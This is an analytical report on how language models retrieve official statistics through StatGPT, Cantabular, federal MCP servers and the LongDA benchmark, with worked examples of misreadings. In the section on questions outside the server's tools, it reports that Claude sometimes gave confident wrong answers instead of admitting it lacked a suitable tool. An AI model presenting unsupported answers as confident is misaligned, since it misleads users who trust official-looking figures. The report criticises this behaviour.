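The OECD, which compiles statistics on its mostly rich member countries, warned in July 2026 that AI systems have no built-in way to tell whether a source has been revised or withdrawn. It cites a study by Thelwall and colleagues (2025), who asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. Agencies could reduce this problem by adding a software-readable label to old pages that marks them as superseded, and by linking them to the current ones.

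### Errors that remain when the model has the data

Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, asked models a wider range of questions, which depended on public data about education and the workforce. The models were good at defining terms and describing broadly where to find data, but much worse at retrieving specific figures, such as enrolment at one school or the earnings of graduates from one programme. Quality was lowest for tasks that required code or other finished products.

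This pattern suggests that being able to explain a statistic is not enough to obtain it. A model can define enrolment correctly and still lack the file with the school's number. It could also have the right file and give a wrong figure because it took the wrong year or counted only full-time students. Both problems could have contributed to the drop in quality.

*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), a study from the US research company Mathematica, tested models on 35 tasks using individual records from the American Community Survey. Some tasks involved estimating weighted population figures, and others the effect of one variable on another. In one condition the models could only reason, without access to the data, while in the other they could write code and run it on the real file. A US government pilot has since run its own baseline tests.

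The models made large errors without the data. Mathematica used this condition mainly to check whether they had already seen the answers in training. *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026), an article about the same work, reports that accuracy on the descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92% across models when they had data and code. Even when they could open the file, the models still made mistakes in steps such as choosing variables, applying weights and writing code.

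When it could run code, ChatGPT 5.1 got all the causal tasks right but got some of the population estimates wrong. Causal analysis is often harder, so the details of the survey file may have given this model more trouble than the statistical methods did. Nigenda and colleagues also report that poor labels, ambiguous metadata and weak documentation lowered performance across models. They don't quantify this effect, and it can't be measured by comparing the two conditions, which differed in access to the data, not in documentation.

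*Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data*, from America's DataHub, describes a project by NORC, the organisation behind the General Social Survey. The project tests Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 both on their own knowledge and with additional context. The published lessons include no accuracy figures, but one is that the models frequently missed important information in metadata, footnotes, release notes and notes on revisions unless the prompt explicitly told them to look.

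This makes it even less certain that an agency's warnings reach the user. NORC's team also found that there can be several valid ways to reach a correct answer, and recommends checking whether the concept and source are right rather than requiring one standard response. The team gave its expert reviewers 25 ready-made question-and-answer pairs because the full set of tests could tire them.

### How StatGPT turns a question into a query

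In the IMF's StatGPT, a language model turns the user's question into a structured query, and an official database supplies the number. Language models are good at recognising that "jobless rate" and "unemployment rate" mean the same thing, but a database is better at returning the same value every time.

Interpreting the question itself takes considerable work. For the request "I would like some indicators of economic growth and inflation for the USA", *StatGPT* (Hurree Gobin, 2024) lists 15 places where a user might look and 11 statistics that might be relevant, including gross domestic product, gross domestic income, two consumer price indices and the price index for personal consumption.

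StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide to the program's source code, lists six steps between the question and the data:

1. The system puts the question into a standard form.
2. It picks out the countries and time periods.
3. It searches for suitable indicators by keyword and by meaning.
4. It chooses datasets that contain them.
5. It checks whether those datasets have values for the requested countries and periods.
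6. It sends an SDMX query and formats the data that come back.

The databases belong to different organisations and don't all use the same version of SDMX. The software company EPAM developed StatGPT with the IMF. Its *StatGPT SDMX Proxy* describes a program that sends each query to the right organisation, such as the IMF or the Bank for International Settlements, and translates between SDMX versions.

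The Global Trusted Data Commons' *GTDC Portal User Guide*, which covers a website that uses StatGPT, gives the simple example query "Show the unemployment rate in the US over the last 5 years." The system takes the figures from the *World Economic Outlook* database. The table below matches the words of the query to the on-screen filters and the database's codes.

| Words in the question | Filter the user can see | Code |
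|---|---|---|
| "the US" | Country: United States | USA |
| "unemployment rate" | Indicator: Unemployment rate | LUR |
| None | Frequency: Annual | A |
| "the last 5 years" | 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2025 | 2020 to 2025 |
| None | Source: World Economic Outlook | WEO |

The query, in simplified form, requests the series USA.LUR.A from the WEO dataset for 2020 to 2025. The database returns one value per year, and StatGPT displays the values in a table and a chart with a link to the source. The user can also view the processing steps, download the data with or without metadata, and open an "Advanced View" that shows the filters and the date of the last update. If a filter is wrong, she can change it and get a new result without asking the model again.

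The system had to fill in two of the five entries in the table, yearly data and the *World Economic Outlook*, because the user never mentioned them. An ordinary chatbot makes the same kinds of choices, but it may not list them anywhere.

### What a user can notice in the filters

The filters let the user check the system's interpretation against what she meant. They are good for catching some misreadings but nearly useless for catching others.

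| Possible misreading | What the screen shows | Would she notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong country | The country's name | Almost certainly |
| Six calendar years instead of five | The start and end dates | Yes, if she counts |
| Yearly averages when she wanted months | "Annual" | Probably |
| An outdated edition | The date of the last update | Only if she knows of a newer one |
| A forecast taken for a final figure | The year, and perhaps a status note | Perhaps |
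| A different definition of unemployment | "Unemployment rate" | Not from the filter |
| A label attached to the wrong series | A label that looks right | No |

The guide's example has one of these problems. The question asked for five years, but the start of 2020 to the end of 2025 is six. Users can easily see and correct this. The choice of yearly data matters more, because an annual average for 2020 hides how high US unemployment went that spring, though the word "Annual" gives the user a fair chance of noticing.

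She is much less likely to notice a problem with the definition, because she typed "unemployment rate" and the filter says "Unemployment rate". If she wants to include people who have given up looking for work, she needs a different measure, and comparing the two phrases won't show her that. A filter can reveal a misreading when its label differs from what the user had in mind, but a user whose own words are repeated in the label needs the definition behind it.

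Metadata can help a person directly here. If the filter were labelled "unemployed people as a percentage of the labour force; excludes people not looking for work", the user could catch the misunderstanding without opening a manual. StatGPT has a glossary and can explain terms on request, but a user who sees nothing wrong has little reason to ask.

StatGPT can also ask the user to choose between datasets. In the guide's example, a user asks, "Give me the data on Japan's government debt for 2023." The system offers either government debt from the *World Economic Outlook* or "detailed portfolio investment in government debt securities" from a balance-of-payments dataset. It recommends the *World Economic Outlook* to anyone who is unsure.

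The two options sound similar but measure different things. The debt figure in the *World Economic Outlook* is what Japan's government owes. When the guide's imaginary user chooses the other dataset, the system asks for the countries "where Japan holds these investment positions", such as the United States or Germany, so the figures cover Japanese holdings of debt securities abroad. An economist would probably realise this from the follow-up question, but someone else might select "all available countries" and report the total as Japan's debt. The system's question helps only if the user understands the difference between the answers. One extra line would have explained it: "money Japan's government owes" or "money that borrowers abroad owe to investors in Japan".

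Even a user who chooses the *World Economic Outlook* can get either gross or net debt, which differed by more than 25 points in Tebrake's example. The user could tell which one they got if the filter included the word "gross" or "net".

*From Natural Language to Structured Solr Queries using LLMs* (2024), a presentation on work with the organisations that sponsor SDMX, describes a separate system in which a model converts a question into filters for a search engine. The example is a request for "PM10 levels produced by industries in the European Community in May 2015", where PM10 means particles small enough to breathe in.

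| Words in the question | Filter | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "European Community" | European Union (28 countries) | EU28 |
| "PM10" | Particulates (PM10) | PM10 |
| "produced by industries" | Total man-made emissions, or industrial combustion | TOT, STAT_COMB_IND |
| "May 2015" | Second quarter of 2015 | Q2, 2015 |

Most people would notice that one month had become three, and they might object that the total includes emissions from outside industry. The problem with "industrial combustion" is harder to notice. It sounds close to "produced by industries", but dust from crushing stone comes from an industry without anything being burned. A user would need the definition of STAT_COMB_IND to know whether the figure includes that dust. She might also have meant the concentration of particles in the air, and "levels" is vague enough that she may not notice a change to emissions.

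### Exact figures for the wrong question

Tebrake and colleagues write that StatGPT ensures users receive "the exact published figures, every time". This reasonably describes a database query. A query for USA.LUR.A in 2023 returns the value stored under that code, and it will return the same value each time unless somebody revises it. A chatbot that generates numbers from memory has no comparable guarantee.

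The claim covers retrieval, however, and not whether the query was the right one. Let q be the share of questions for which the query matches what the user meant. If retrieval is perfect, the error rate is

e = 1 − q.

Even with perfect retrieval, one answer in ten is wrong when q = 0.9. Unlike an ordinary chatbot's wrong answers, these are all real official figures.

This can make the errors harder to catch. Someone who doubts the chatbot's debt figure of 117.1 can look in the *World Economic Outlook* and find that it isn't there. If StatGPT returns 97.594 to someone who wanted gross debt, she can follow the link, find that number in the IMF's database and wrongly conclude that the answer is correct. Looking up the number only confirms that it was copied correctly. To find the error, she has to compare the definition of the series with her question.

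Piela makes the same distinction in the Statistics Finland proposal. He warns that an API can return correct values without enough information about what they mean, and that an agent can run a query that is technically valid but statistically wrong. Verhulst and Zable give the example of a system that treats "inflation" as whichever indicator is most readily available. They add that gaps in metadata can lead even a well-designed system to use the wrong series, unit or period. Tebrake and colleagues' plan for making official statistics ready for AI also includes better metadata, alongside open APIs and stronger governance.

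The "every time" guarantee also has practical limits. StatGPT's source-code guide lists tools that search publications and the web as well as the tool that queries databases. The guarantee can't cover a figure from a publication in the same way, because that figure comes through the kind of document search that may have failed in the IMF's own test of ChatGPT. Nellis and Furness describe StatGPT as passing the retrieved data to a language model that answers the original question. That model could in principle misstate a number in its written summary even when the table beside it is correct, so the table is safer to rely on.

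An exact published figure can also be out of date. Hurree Gobin says one of the main difficulties for users is that official statistics are repeatedly redistributed, which causes confusion about vintages. Fetching data from the original producer avoids most old copies. A saved answer still needs to include the edition and date, because without them nobody can tell later whether a mismatch comes from a revision or a mistake.

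How many misreadings users catch depends on how they use the filters. In a hypothetical example, StatGPT misreads 100 of 1,000 questions, and 60 of those misreadings are visible in the filters. If users open the filters for half of the 60 and notice the problem in 80% of those cases, they catch 60 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 and miss 76. If every user opened the filters, they would still miss 52, including the 40 that aren't visible there. The example shows why better labels and more frequent checking are both necessary.

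The order of events probably also matters. In the guide, StatGPT returns the data and the user can then open the Advanced View, but someone who already has a plausible number and a chart may not bother. The system could instead put its interpretation next to the result, for example "US unemployment rate, yearly average, 2020 to 2025, *World Economic Outlook*, gives 2025 as a forecast". The user would then see a checkable claim without clicking anything.

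According to a press release from EPAM, more than 100 representatives of statistical organisations evaluated StatGPT 2.0 on eight public datasets. Nellis and Furness had seen only demonstrations of StatGPT by mid-2025, but they considered the approach sound and recommended testing it on British data. A good test would score whether the system selected the right series separately from whether it retrieved the right value. It would also include questions with several reasonable interpretations and record whether users noticed when the system used an interpretation they had not intended.

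### Cantabular's version for census records

Cantabular, a company that makes software for publishing census tables, has developed a similar design for a different kind of data. *Responsible AI in Official Statistics with Cantabular* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a language model that only translates a person's request into a formal query and doesn't calculate anything or interpret the results. The company's established statistical software produces the table and applies disclosure control, the rules that prevent anyone from identifying individuals in the data.

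StatGPT looks up figures that agencies have already published. Cantabular's system works with sensitive individual records and can create a table nobody has made before. There may be no published figure to compare it with, so the query is even more important to anyone checking the result.

A question about car ownership shows what can go wrong. Suppose a very small area has three households. One has four people and a car, and the other two each have one person and no car. A user asks, "What share of the area has no car?"

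| What the query counts | Without a car | Total | Share without a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| People | 2 | 6 | 33% |

The software would calculate either share correctly. If the query on the screen shows "Households", a user who wanted the share of people could notice the mismatch, but she might miss a less obvious choice, such as whether the count includes students who live in the area only during term. A real system would also withhold or alter a table this small, and the user would need a note explaining why.

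Keeping the calculation outside the model makes an audit much easier. An auditor does not have to examine new code for every answer, because the same tested software handles every query. Given the same query, data and disclosure rules, she should be able to reproduce the table. The model may still translate the same question into a different query on another day, and a slight change in wording could produce a query about people rather than households. The auditor therefore needs the user's original question as well as the query to judge whether the query was appropriate.

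## The US government pilot that connected models to spending and health data

StatGPT and Cantabular's system are complete applications that their makers control. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a data owner can instead connect its data to chatbots that people already use. Hoppe and colleagues had called for tests of this approach, and early-career technologists in the U.S. Digital Corps, a fellowship at the General Services Administration, ran one in July and August 2025. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues found in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* that models could almost never retrieve the right figure by themselves but nearly always could through the team's MCP servers. But a server also led one model to answer questions that it had no suitable tool for.

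The team chose two very different datasets, PLACES and USAspending. PLACES, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), contains estimates of health measures for US counties, towns, ZIP codes and census tracts, produced by a statistical model that combines a national health survey with census data. USAspending, a Treasury website, covers federal contracts, grants and loans, with data from more than 400 government sources.

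### How a model calls an MCP server

Suppose someone asks what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018.

1. The chatbot application gets a list of tools from the server. A tool is a small program for one task, and it comes with a name, a description and a list of parameters, which are the values it needs.
2. The model compares the question with the descriptions and picks "get_cdc_places_data", whose description is "fetches data from the CDC PLACES dataset".
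3. The model fills in the parameters. Here these are the year (2018), the measure (DENTIST) and the type of area (county).
4. The application sends them to the server, which turns them into a query for the dataset's API.
5. The API returns the matching data, and the server passes them to the model.
6. The model reads the data and writes an answer.

The model has to interpret something when it picks the tool, fills in the parameters and writes the answer. Ordinary software does the rest.

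The tool descriptions are therefore a kind of codebook that the model reads just before it needs the information. Mendoza and colleagues recommend describing each tool's purpose and parameters at length, with permitted values, sample calls and hints about when to use it. A one-line description leaves many details unspecified. PLACES, for example, has both crude rates, which describe the people who live in an area, and age-adjusted rates, which show what the rate would be if the area had a standard mix of ages. In West Lafayette, Indiana, a university town, 26.5% of adults lacked social support in 2022 by the crude rate and 22.3% by the age-adjusted rate. A good description would explain which rate the tool returns and when each is suitable.

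### Tests without a server

In the baseline test, the team asked the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (Flash 2.5) 18 questions about PLACES and 22 about USAspending. They asked each question ten times, always in a new conversation. Some questions required a single figure, others a comparison, and others an explanation of how the data were made.

ChatGPT and Gemini both scored 0% on retrieving figures from USAspending. For PLACES, the report's summary gives 2.1%, while a later passage gives 5% for ChatGPT and 0% for Gemini. The 2.1% can't be a simple share of the 120 PLACES trials, because no whole number of correct answers gives that percentage. The discrepancy hardly matters, because every reported score is 5% or lower.

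The models failed in different ways. ChatGPT gave wrong answers in 73% of the PLACES retrieval trials, and Gemini declined to answer in 63%.

The team then gave ChatGPT six retrieval questions per dataset under seven prompt conditions.

| What the prompt contained | What happened |
|---|---|
| The question alone; a request for sources; a request for sources and reasons for choosing them | ChatGPT often used other websites with outdated figures |
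| The name of the dataset | No improvement for PLACES; for USAspending, it often failed to find the right page |
| A request to write the API query | For PLACES, the query almost always had wrong or missing parameters |
| The same request with a link to the API documentation | PLACES queries were still mostly invalid; USAspending queries were generally close but needed small corrections |
| The correct API response | ChatGPT gave the right answer |

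The pilot came closest to testing documentation by itself when it gave models a link to the documentation. The link seems to have helped much more with USAspending, which has detailed guidance for developers, than with PLACES, whose documentation mainly explains the website. Across the tests, only 17% of ChatGPT's API queries were valid.

Mendoza and colleagues concluded that models can interpret federal data well once they have them, because ChatGPT got a perfect score when given the correct API response. This may be too generous, since ChatGPT mainly had to find the right value in a short record. The record labeled the year and county, and a person had already chosen the dataset, measure, year and place. The result also rests on only 12 answers, so the true error rate could still be fairly high.

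Much of the problem at baseline was that the chatbots could not reach the data. Both websites load their figures with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, and the team believes the chatbots' web tools did not run it, so a chatbot could open the page and find no data there. In one USAspending test, an agent that could operate a browser loaded the pages but failed to set the right filters. It took more than 16 minutes to reach a wrong answer, while the right answer took about a minute with the MCP server. These models are now well over a year old, and newer agents would probably do better at baseline.

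### The right year in the wrong release

Most of the wrong answers about PLACES came from confusing the release year with the survey year. CDC publishes a new release every year, but most figures in it come from a survey two years earlier, so the 2024 release has data for 2022. When the team asked for a 2022 figure, the models typically looked in the 2022 release.

This kind of mistake is easy to miss. The correct crude rate of adult asthma in Miami-Dade County, Florida, for 2022 is 9.0%. A model that took the rate from the 2022 release would probably get a figure for 2020, which would look normal because asthma rates don't usually change much in two years. The answer would still have the right county, measure and dataset.

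The two-year rule also has exceptions. The catalogue entries for two releases, CDC's *PLACES* (2024) and *PLACES* (2023), list measures that the survey covers only every other year.

| Release | Survey year for most measures | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2021 (29 measures) | 2020 for 7 measures, including dental visits and sleeping less than 7 hours |
| 2024 | 2022 (36 measures) | 2021 for 4 measures of blood pressure and cholesterol |

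Suppose a developer wrote a rule that always picks the release by adding two to the requested year. A question about high blood pressure in 2022 would lead to the 2024 release, which has the 2021 figure. The server needs to know the survey year for each measure and return it with the value. The answer can then give the year of the data instead of repeating the year in the question, and a user can see if they differ.

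Mendoza and colleagues found the 2023 release's survey year on an API page outside CDC's website, but not on CDC's methodology page or in its FAQ. The API page did not explain that other releases have a similar lag. They argue that much of this knowledge is known only to the staff who maintain a dataset, and that these staff should help design the tools from the start. An expert who knows about the lag can put it in the description of the "year" parameter, where the model will read it before every call.

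### Models that could explain the data

The same models did very well on questions about methodology. For PLACES, ChatGPT answered 93% of these correctly and Gemini 88%, and both scored 100% for USAspending. They could explain that PLACES defines short sleep as less than seven hours a night, or that a subaward is money that the first recipient of federal funds passes on to someone else. These explanations were in ordinary text on the web and may also have been in the models' training data.

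So a good explanation of a dataset is poor evidence that a model has used it correctly. Tyagi and colleagues saw a similar gap with education data, but the PLACES result is more worrying because ChatGPT usually went on to give a figure.

Mendoza and colleagues call the effect "a veneer of authority". A user who doesn't know PLACES might check the chatbot's source, find a link to the real PLACES website and trust the number. In many cases, the number did not come from PLACES. The link only confirms that the dataset exists. To check the figure, the user has to open the right release and select the measure, the place and the type of rate. ChatGPT sent 12 million visits to federal websites in August 2025, so even a small share of misled users could be a lot of people.

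A more useful citation would be "crude rate, 2022 survey data, 2024 release, Miami-Dade County". A user could check it against the website even if she knew little about how CDC makes the estimates.

### Results with the servers

For the final test, the team switched to Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as the only model that could use MCP at the time, and wrote ten new PLACES questions. The rise from about 0% to 100% may therefore reflect these changes as well as the server. The fair comparison is between Claude with the server and Claude without it.

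| Questions | Claude alone | Claude with the server |
|---|---|---|
| PLACES, 10 questions | No answers, only instructions for finding the data | 100% correct |
| USAspending, 19 questions that the tools covered | Mostly failed on questions that needed data | 89.5% correct |
| USAspending, 3 questions that the tools did not cover | Mostly no answer | No improvement, and some wrong answers |

Claude alone failed on 15 of the 22 USAspending questions, and it usually said that it could not get the data. Its 89.5% score with the server matches 17 correct answers out of 19. One of the two failures occurred because part of the USAspending API was down, and the other was a partly correct answer.

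The report's headline result is a rise in accuracy from 18% to 95%. Both figures appear to be averages of the scores on the two datasets. The 95% averages 100% and 89.5%, and the 18% averages 0% for PLACES and 37% (7 of 19) for USAspending. Both figures leave out the three questions that the tools did not cover. If Claude got all three wrong with the server, it answered 27 of the 32 questions correctly, or 84%. The team's announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (2026), describes accuracy as improving "by 95%", but it rose to 95%, an increase of 77 percentage points.

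The number of trials per question is also unclear, because the method description gives ten and the notes to the PLACES chart give five. More trials would show how consistent Claude was, but they would not make ten questions representative of what people ask about PLACES.

Seven of the 19 covered USAspending questions were about methodology, which models could already answer well from the web. On the 12 that needed spending data, Claude with the server got 10 or 11 right, depending on which question had the partly correct answer. That is still a large improvement, but the pilot doesn't show how much of it came from the descriptions and how much from the data connection, because the servers supplied both. A further test could keep the same tools and compare short descriptions with detailed ones.

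The team graded answers as correct, partly correct, incorrect or missing, and accepted a correct answer even if the model used a tool they hadn't intended. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but readers can't tell from such a score whether the answers stated the year or type of rate used. FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data* describes a live demonstration in which Claude's answer about short sleep in Worcester County included a confidence interval and the county's population. The interval would help a user judge whether the figure suits their purpose.

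### Misreadings in the answer key

The team also seems to have misread data in its own answer key. One baseline question asked which Florida county has the most adults with depression, and how many. The key gives Bradford County with 5,110 adults, or Putnam County with 14,934 on an age-adjusted basis. But the key also lists 193,043 adults with asthma in Miami-Dade, at a rate of 9.0%, which implies about 2.1 million adults there. Even if only 1% of them had depression, Miami-Dade would have more adults with depression than Putnam. A model that correctly answered "Miami-Dade" would have been marked wrong, apparently because the team looked for the highest rate instead of the largest number.

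The answer keys also treat uncertainty inconsistently. According to the baseline key, the confidence intervals for diabetes in two counties are too wide for a meaningful comparison. One question in the MCP test was whether physical or mental distress was more common in a ZIP code, and the answer in its key is physical distress, by 12.2% to 12.0%. That 0.2-point difference is probably too small to support an answer, because both figures are modelled estimates for a small area. Even for smoking in Kings County, New York, which has far more people than a typical ZIP code, the PLACES interval is 10.5% to 13.0%. Claude had a perfect score on PLACES, so it must have answered physical distress.

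Mendoza and colleagues describe their checking as slow and manual. They recommend separate tests of whether the model chose the right tool, used the right parameters, received accurate data and interpreted the data correctly. Separate tests would have made it easier to find questions the model had misread, because testers would have compared the parameters with the question as well as the answer with the answer key.

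### Questions outside the server's tools

USAspending's API has more than a hundred endpoints, which are addresses for different kinds of request, and the team's server covered only some of them. Three questions needed endpoints that the server lacked. They were about the Education Department's direct payments to individuals in 2020, whether New York's or California's top five recipients got more money in 2022, and how disaster spending changed from 2020 to 2023.

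Without the server, Claude mostly gave no answer to these questions. With it, Claude tried to use the available tools and sometimes gave a wrong answer with confidence. Mendoza and colleagues rightly consider this worse for the user than admitting failure. They attribute the problem to their unfinished server, not to MCP itself, but most servers will be incomplete in some way, and users rarely know where the gaps are.

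In an invented example, a user asks which company received the most federal money, but the server can only list individual awards. Company A has three awards of $40 million each, and Company B has one of $100 million. A model that picks the largest award will name Company B, although Company A received $120 million in total. The wrong answer is convincing because the $100 million is an official figure that the user would find on the website.

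The team also reports that models with MCP declined to answer in 3.4% of trials. In the baseline tests, ChatGPT declined 22% of retrieval questions and Gemini 80%. This comparison overstates the evidence for the server's effect, because Claude is a different model and the questions were different. Some of the drop is also welcome, since a model with the right data should answer. The three uncovered questions are better evidence of harm because the team gave them to Claude with and without the server, but three questions are too few to estimate how often the harm occurs.

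The potential harm depends on how many questions the tools don't cover. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, and the tools cover 800 of them. The model gets 5% of those wrong, which is 40 errors. It gives wrong answers to half of the other 200 and declines the rest, which adds 100 errors. Users get 760 correct answers that they might not have had before, but more than 70% of the errors come from the questions the tools don't cover, and further improving the existing tools would do little to reduce those errors.

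Mendoza and colleagues suggest several remedies that they say still need research, including instructions to decline questions outside a tool's scope, checks on results before the user sees them, and messages that explain a tool's limits. Tool descriptions could also list what a tool cannot do. For example, "Lists individual awards; do not use for totals by recipient" would address the invented mistake, and it would also help a person checking the answer. The team also recommends auditing all tool calls, which would let a reviewer see that the model had used a list of awards to answer a question about totals.

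### Federal servers since the pilot

The Census Bureau has published an official MCP server for its data. FedScoop reported in early 2026 that the server did not yet cover all the bureau's data and was the only entry on the General Services Administration's public list of MCP servers for open government data. Luke Keller, the bureau's chief innovation officer, called MCP "one of many answers".

The U.S. Census Bureau's guide to the server lists tools for finding datasets, finding the areas a dataset covers, converting place names to official codes and fetching figures. The model has to make several choices when it uses the tool that fetches figures, and a mistake in any of them could be hard to notice.

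| Choice | Example | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | acs/acs1, the one-year American Community Survey | The five-year version averages a longer period |
| Year | 2023 | In the five-year version, this means 2019 to 2023 |
| Variable | B01001_001E, total population | B01001_002E counts only males |
| Area | Los Angeles | The county has far more people than the city |
| Descriptive labels | Off unless the model requests them | A code comes back without its meaning |

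The labels matter most for checking. When they are on, someone reading the server's reply can see that a figure covers only males without looking up the code. The server's logging is also off by default, so a record of the calls would normally have to come from the chatbot application.

Users have to run the server on their own computers, which requires an access key and some technical skill. This probably limits its use to developers and researchers for now. Mendoza and colleagues also found several unofficial servers for Census and USAspending data. An answer from one of these could contain official figures but rely on descriptions that nobody at the agency had approved. Mendoza and colleagues propose an official registry where agencies would list servers they had tested for accuracy and security.

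The Government Publishing Office (GPO) has released a preview of a server for federal laws, regulations and congressional documents. According to GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, the server gives every model the same response to the same request. As with StatGPT, a model can still send the wrong request.

GPO's announcement and the Census Bureau's guide give no accuracy figures, so they add little to the pilot's evidence on whether models use such servers correctly. At a January 2026 seminar, Mendoza said researchers still needed to measure accuracy, user behaviour and the effects of adoption (NISS, *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data*, 2026). A study of user behaviour could show whether people look at the parameters. The federal evaluation project that NORC is working on has a somewhat wider aim than the pilot. Its original scope includes the relevance and explainability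 of models' answers as well as their accuracy (America's DataHub, 2025).

In October 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis launched an MCP connector for FRED, its collection of economic data. The St. Louis Fed's *Connect your AI assistant to FRED* (2026) lists five tools, which search the collection, read metadata and methodology notes, retrieve figures, create downloads, and draw graphs that link to the FRED website. The link should help users identify the series behind a graph.

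The announcement promises "reliable answers" but includes no test results. One example question is how unemployment has changed since the start of the year, which the assistant is supposed to answer by finding the headline series and fetching the data. These steps don't include the tool for reading metadata, so the assistant may not have information on whether the series is seasonally adjusted unless the retrieval tool returns it with the figures.

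## LongDA: models given the full documentation of national surveys

The servers in the federal pilot came with short tool descriptions that people had written for models. Most survey files instead come with codebooks and technical reports written for human analysts, and a model has to find what it needs in them. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test published in January, measures how well models do this with 17 US national surveys. The best model scored about 69%. However, it often seems to have identified which variables to look for before it opened the documentation, so its correct answers are weak evidence that the documentation guided it.

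### How the test works

The surveys come from six federal agencies and cover subjects such as health, work, education and state finances. The documentation for a question averages about 263,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), or roughly 200,000 words. The longest set has more than 735,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues took 505 questions and their answers from 30 official publications whose results could be reproduced from the public data. Each question comes with the required answer format and, where necessary, a definition. For example, one question asks what share of adults aged 20 and over are obese, defined as having a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more. A model can use the data files and the documentation, but not the publication.

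The models work in an agent framework called LongTA, which gives them tools to open chosen pages, search for an exact keyword, retrieve relevant passages, take notes, record answers and save code. An agent gets all the questions from one publication together and has up to 100 steps, writing and running Python in each.

The main measure is the match rate, the share of answers that are close enough to the published figure. If the published figure is a, the permitted error is

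max(0.05 × |a|, 1).

For an obesity rate of 40.3%, any answer from about 38.3% to 42.3% counts as correct. For a rate of 9.4%, the permitted error is one percentage point, because 5% of 9.4 is less than 1. The rule can be very loose when the unit is large. One question asks for the states' total revenue in trillions of dollars. If the answer were $2.5 trillion, anything from $1.5 trillion to $3.5 trillion would count as correct.

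The ranking of the models hardly changed when Li and colleagues varied the 5% tolerance, so 5% is reasonable for comparing models. It is less suitable for finding misreadings, because an answer based on a misreading still counts as correct if the error falls within the tolerance.

### Results for GPT-5 and open models

The first two columns of figures below come from Li and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from those. Most of the match rates don't correspond to a whole number of questions, so list answers probably earned partial credit.

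| Model | Answers in a valid format | Match rate | Lost to wrong numbers in valid answers | Match rate among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 69.2% | 21.9 points | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.3% | 53.0% | 14.3 points | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5% | 40.8% | 28.7 points | 59% |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.5% | 28.3% | 22.2 points | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 12.2% | 34.4 points | 26% |

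DeepSeek-V3.2, the best open model, scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 because it left many more questions without a valid answer. The answers it gave were slightly more accurate than GPT-5's, though it may have answered the easier questions. GPT-5 was arguably riskier, since it lost more of its score to wrong numbers, which are harder to notice than missing answers.

Li and colleagues averaged all the models' scores for each survey and found that scores were slightly lower for surveys with longer documentation. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health was an exception. Its documentation is extremely long, but the models did comparatively well, probably because its public file includes many variables that the agency has already derived from the raw answers. For some surveys, adding ready-made variables may therefore help models more than shortening the codebook.

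More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5 scored 68.9% on its high reasoning setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning version did worse than the ordinary one. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right information in the documents.

All these models date from 2025, and there don't seem to be any published LongDA scores for their successors, which would probably do better. The nearest newer results come from *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on long data analyses. The open model Kimi-K2.6 averaged only 39.7, comparable to some of the proprietary models. But the test mainly measures whether an agent can keep track of an analysis over many turns, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the same models would read a survey's documentation.

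### Wrong variables, weights and populations

To answer a LongDA question, an agent has to find the right variables, apply the right weights and select the right population. Li and colleagues don't count how often agents got each of these wrong. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews Americans at home and then examines many of them in mobile centres, illustrates the mistakes an agent can make.

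| Choice | What the analyst needs to know | A mistake that causes no software error |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | The age column records everyone aged 80 or over as 80 | Treating 80 as an exact age, although the mean in this group is 85 |
| Code | In the education column, 5 is a college degree and 9 is "Don't know" | Counting the people under code 9 as the most educated |
| Weight | BMI comes from the examination, so it needs the examination weight | Using the interview weight |
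| Population | The official obesity figures exclude pregnant women | Including every adult with a valid BMI |

Omitting the weights altogether can do more damage. One example is the question "What share of Hispanic adults have high blood pressure?", answered with data from an invented survey that deliberately samples many older people.

| Age | People in the sample | With high blood pressure | People each one represents | Population | Population with high blood pressure |
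|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and over | 400 | 240 | 500 | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| 18 to 59 | 600 | 90 | 1,500 | 900,000 | 135,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 330 | | 1,100,000 | 255,000 |

The share of people with high blood pressure is 330 / 1,000 = 33.0% without weights and 255,000 / 1,100,000 = 23.2% with them. The unweighted figure is too high because the older group, which has high blood pressure more often, makes up 40% of the sample but only 18% of the population.

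The real figures are very similar. CDC's *Weighting*, a tutorial for NHANES users, gives 23.1% with weights and 33.4% without for Hispanic adults in 2015–2016, and 32.1% and 35.9% for all adults. Neither number in each pair looks wrong. Both unweighted figures would fall outside LongDA's tolerance, but a user would need some other clue to the error, such as the denominator. Anyone who knows that the survey needs weights would notice the problem in "33.0% of 1,000 respondents" but not in "33.0%" alone.

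Choosing between several weights is harder. CDC tells analysts to use the weight that belongs to the variable collected from the fewest people. An analysis of diagnosed diabetes and poverty needs the interview weight, because both variables come from the interview. If the analyst adds measured blood pressure, the analysis needs the examination weight instead. Adding fasting triglycerides, a blood fat, requires a third weight for people who fasted. The right weight for the same question about income can therefore depend on which other variables are in the analysis.

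This choice has probably become more important, because more people now skip the examination and the interview weight does not correct for that. In 2015–2016, only about 4% of the people interviewed skipped it. In the 2021–2023 data that LongDA uses, 26% did (3,073 of 11,933).

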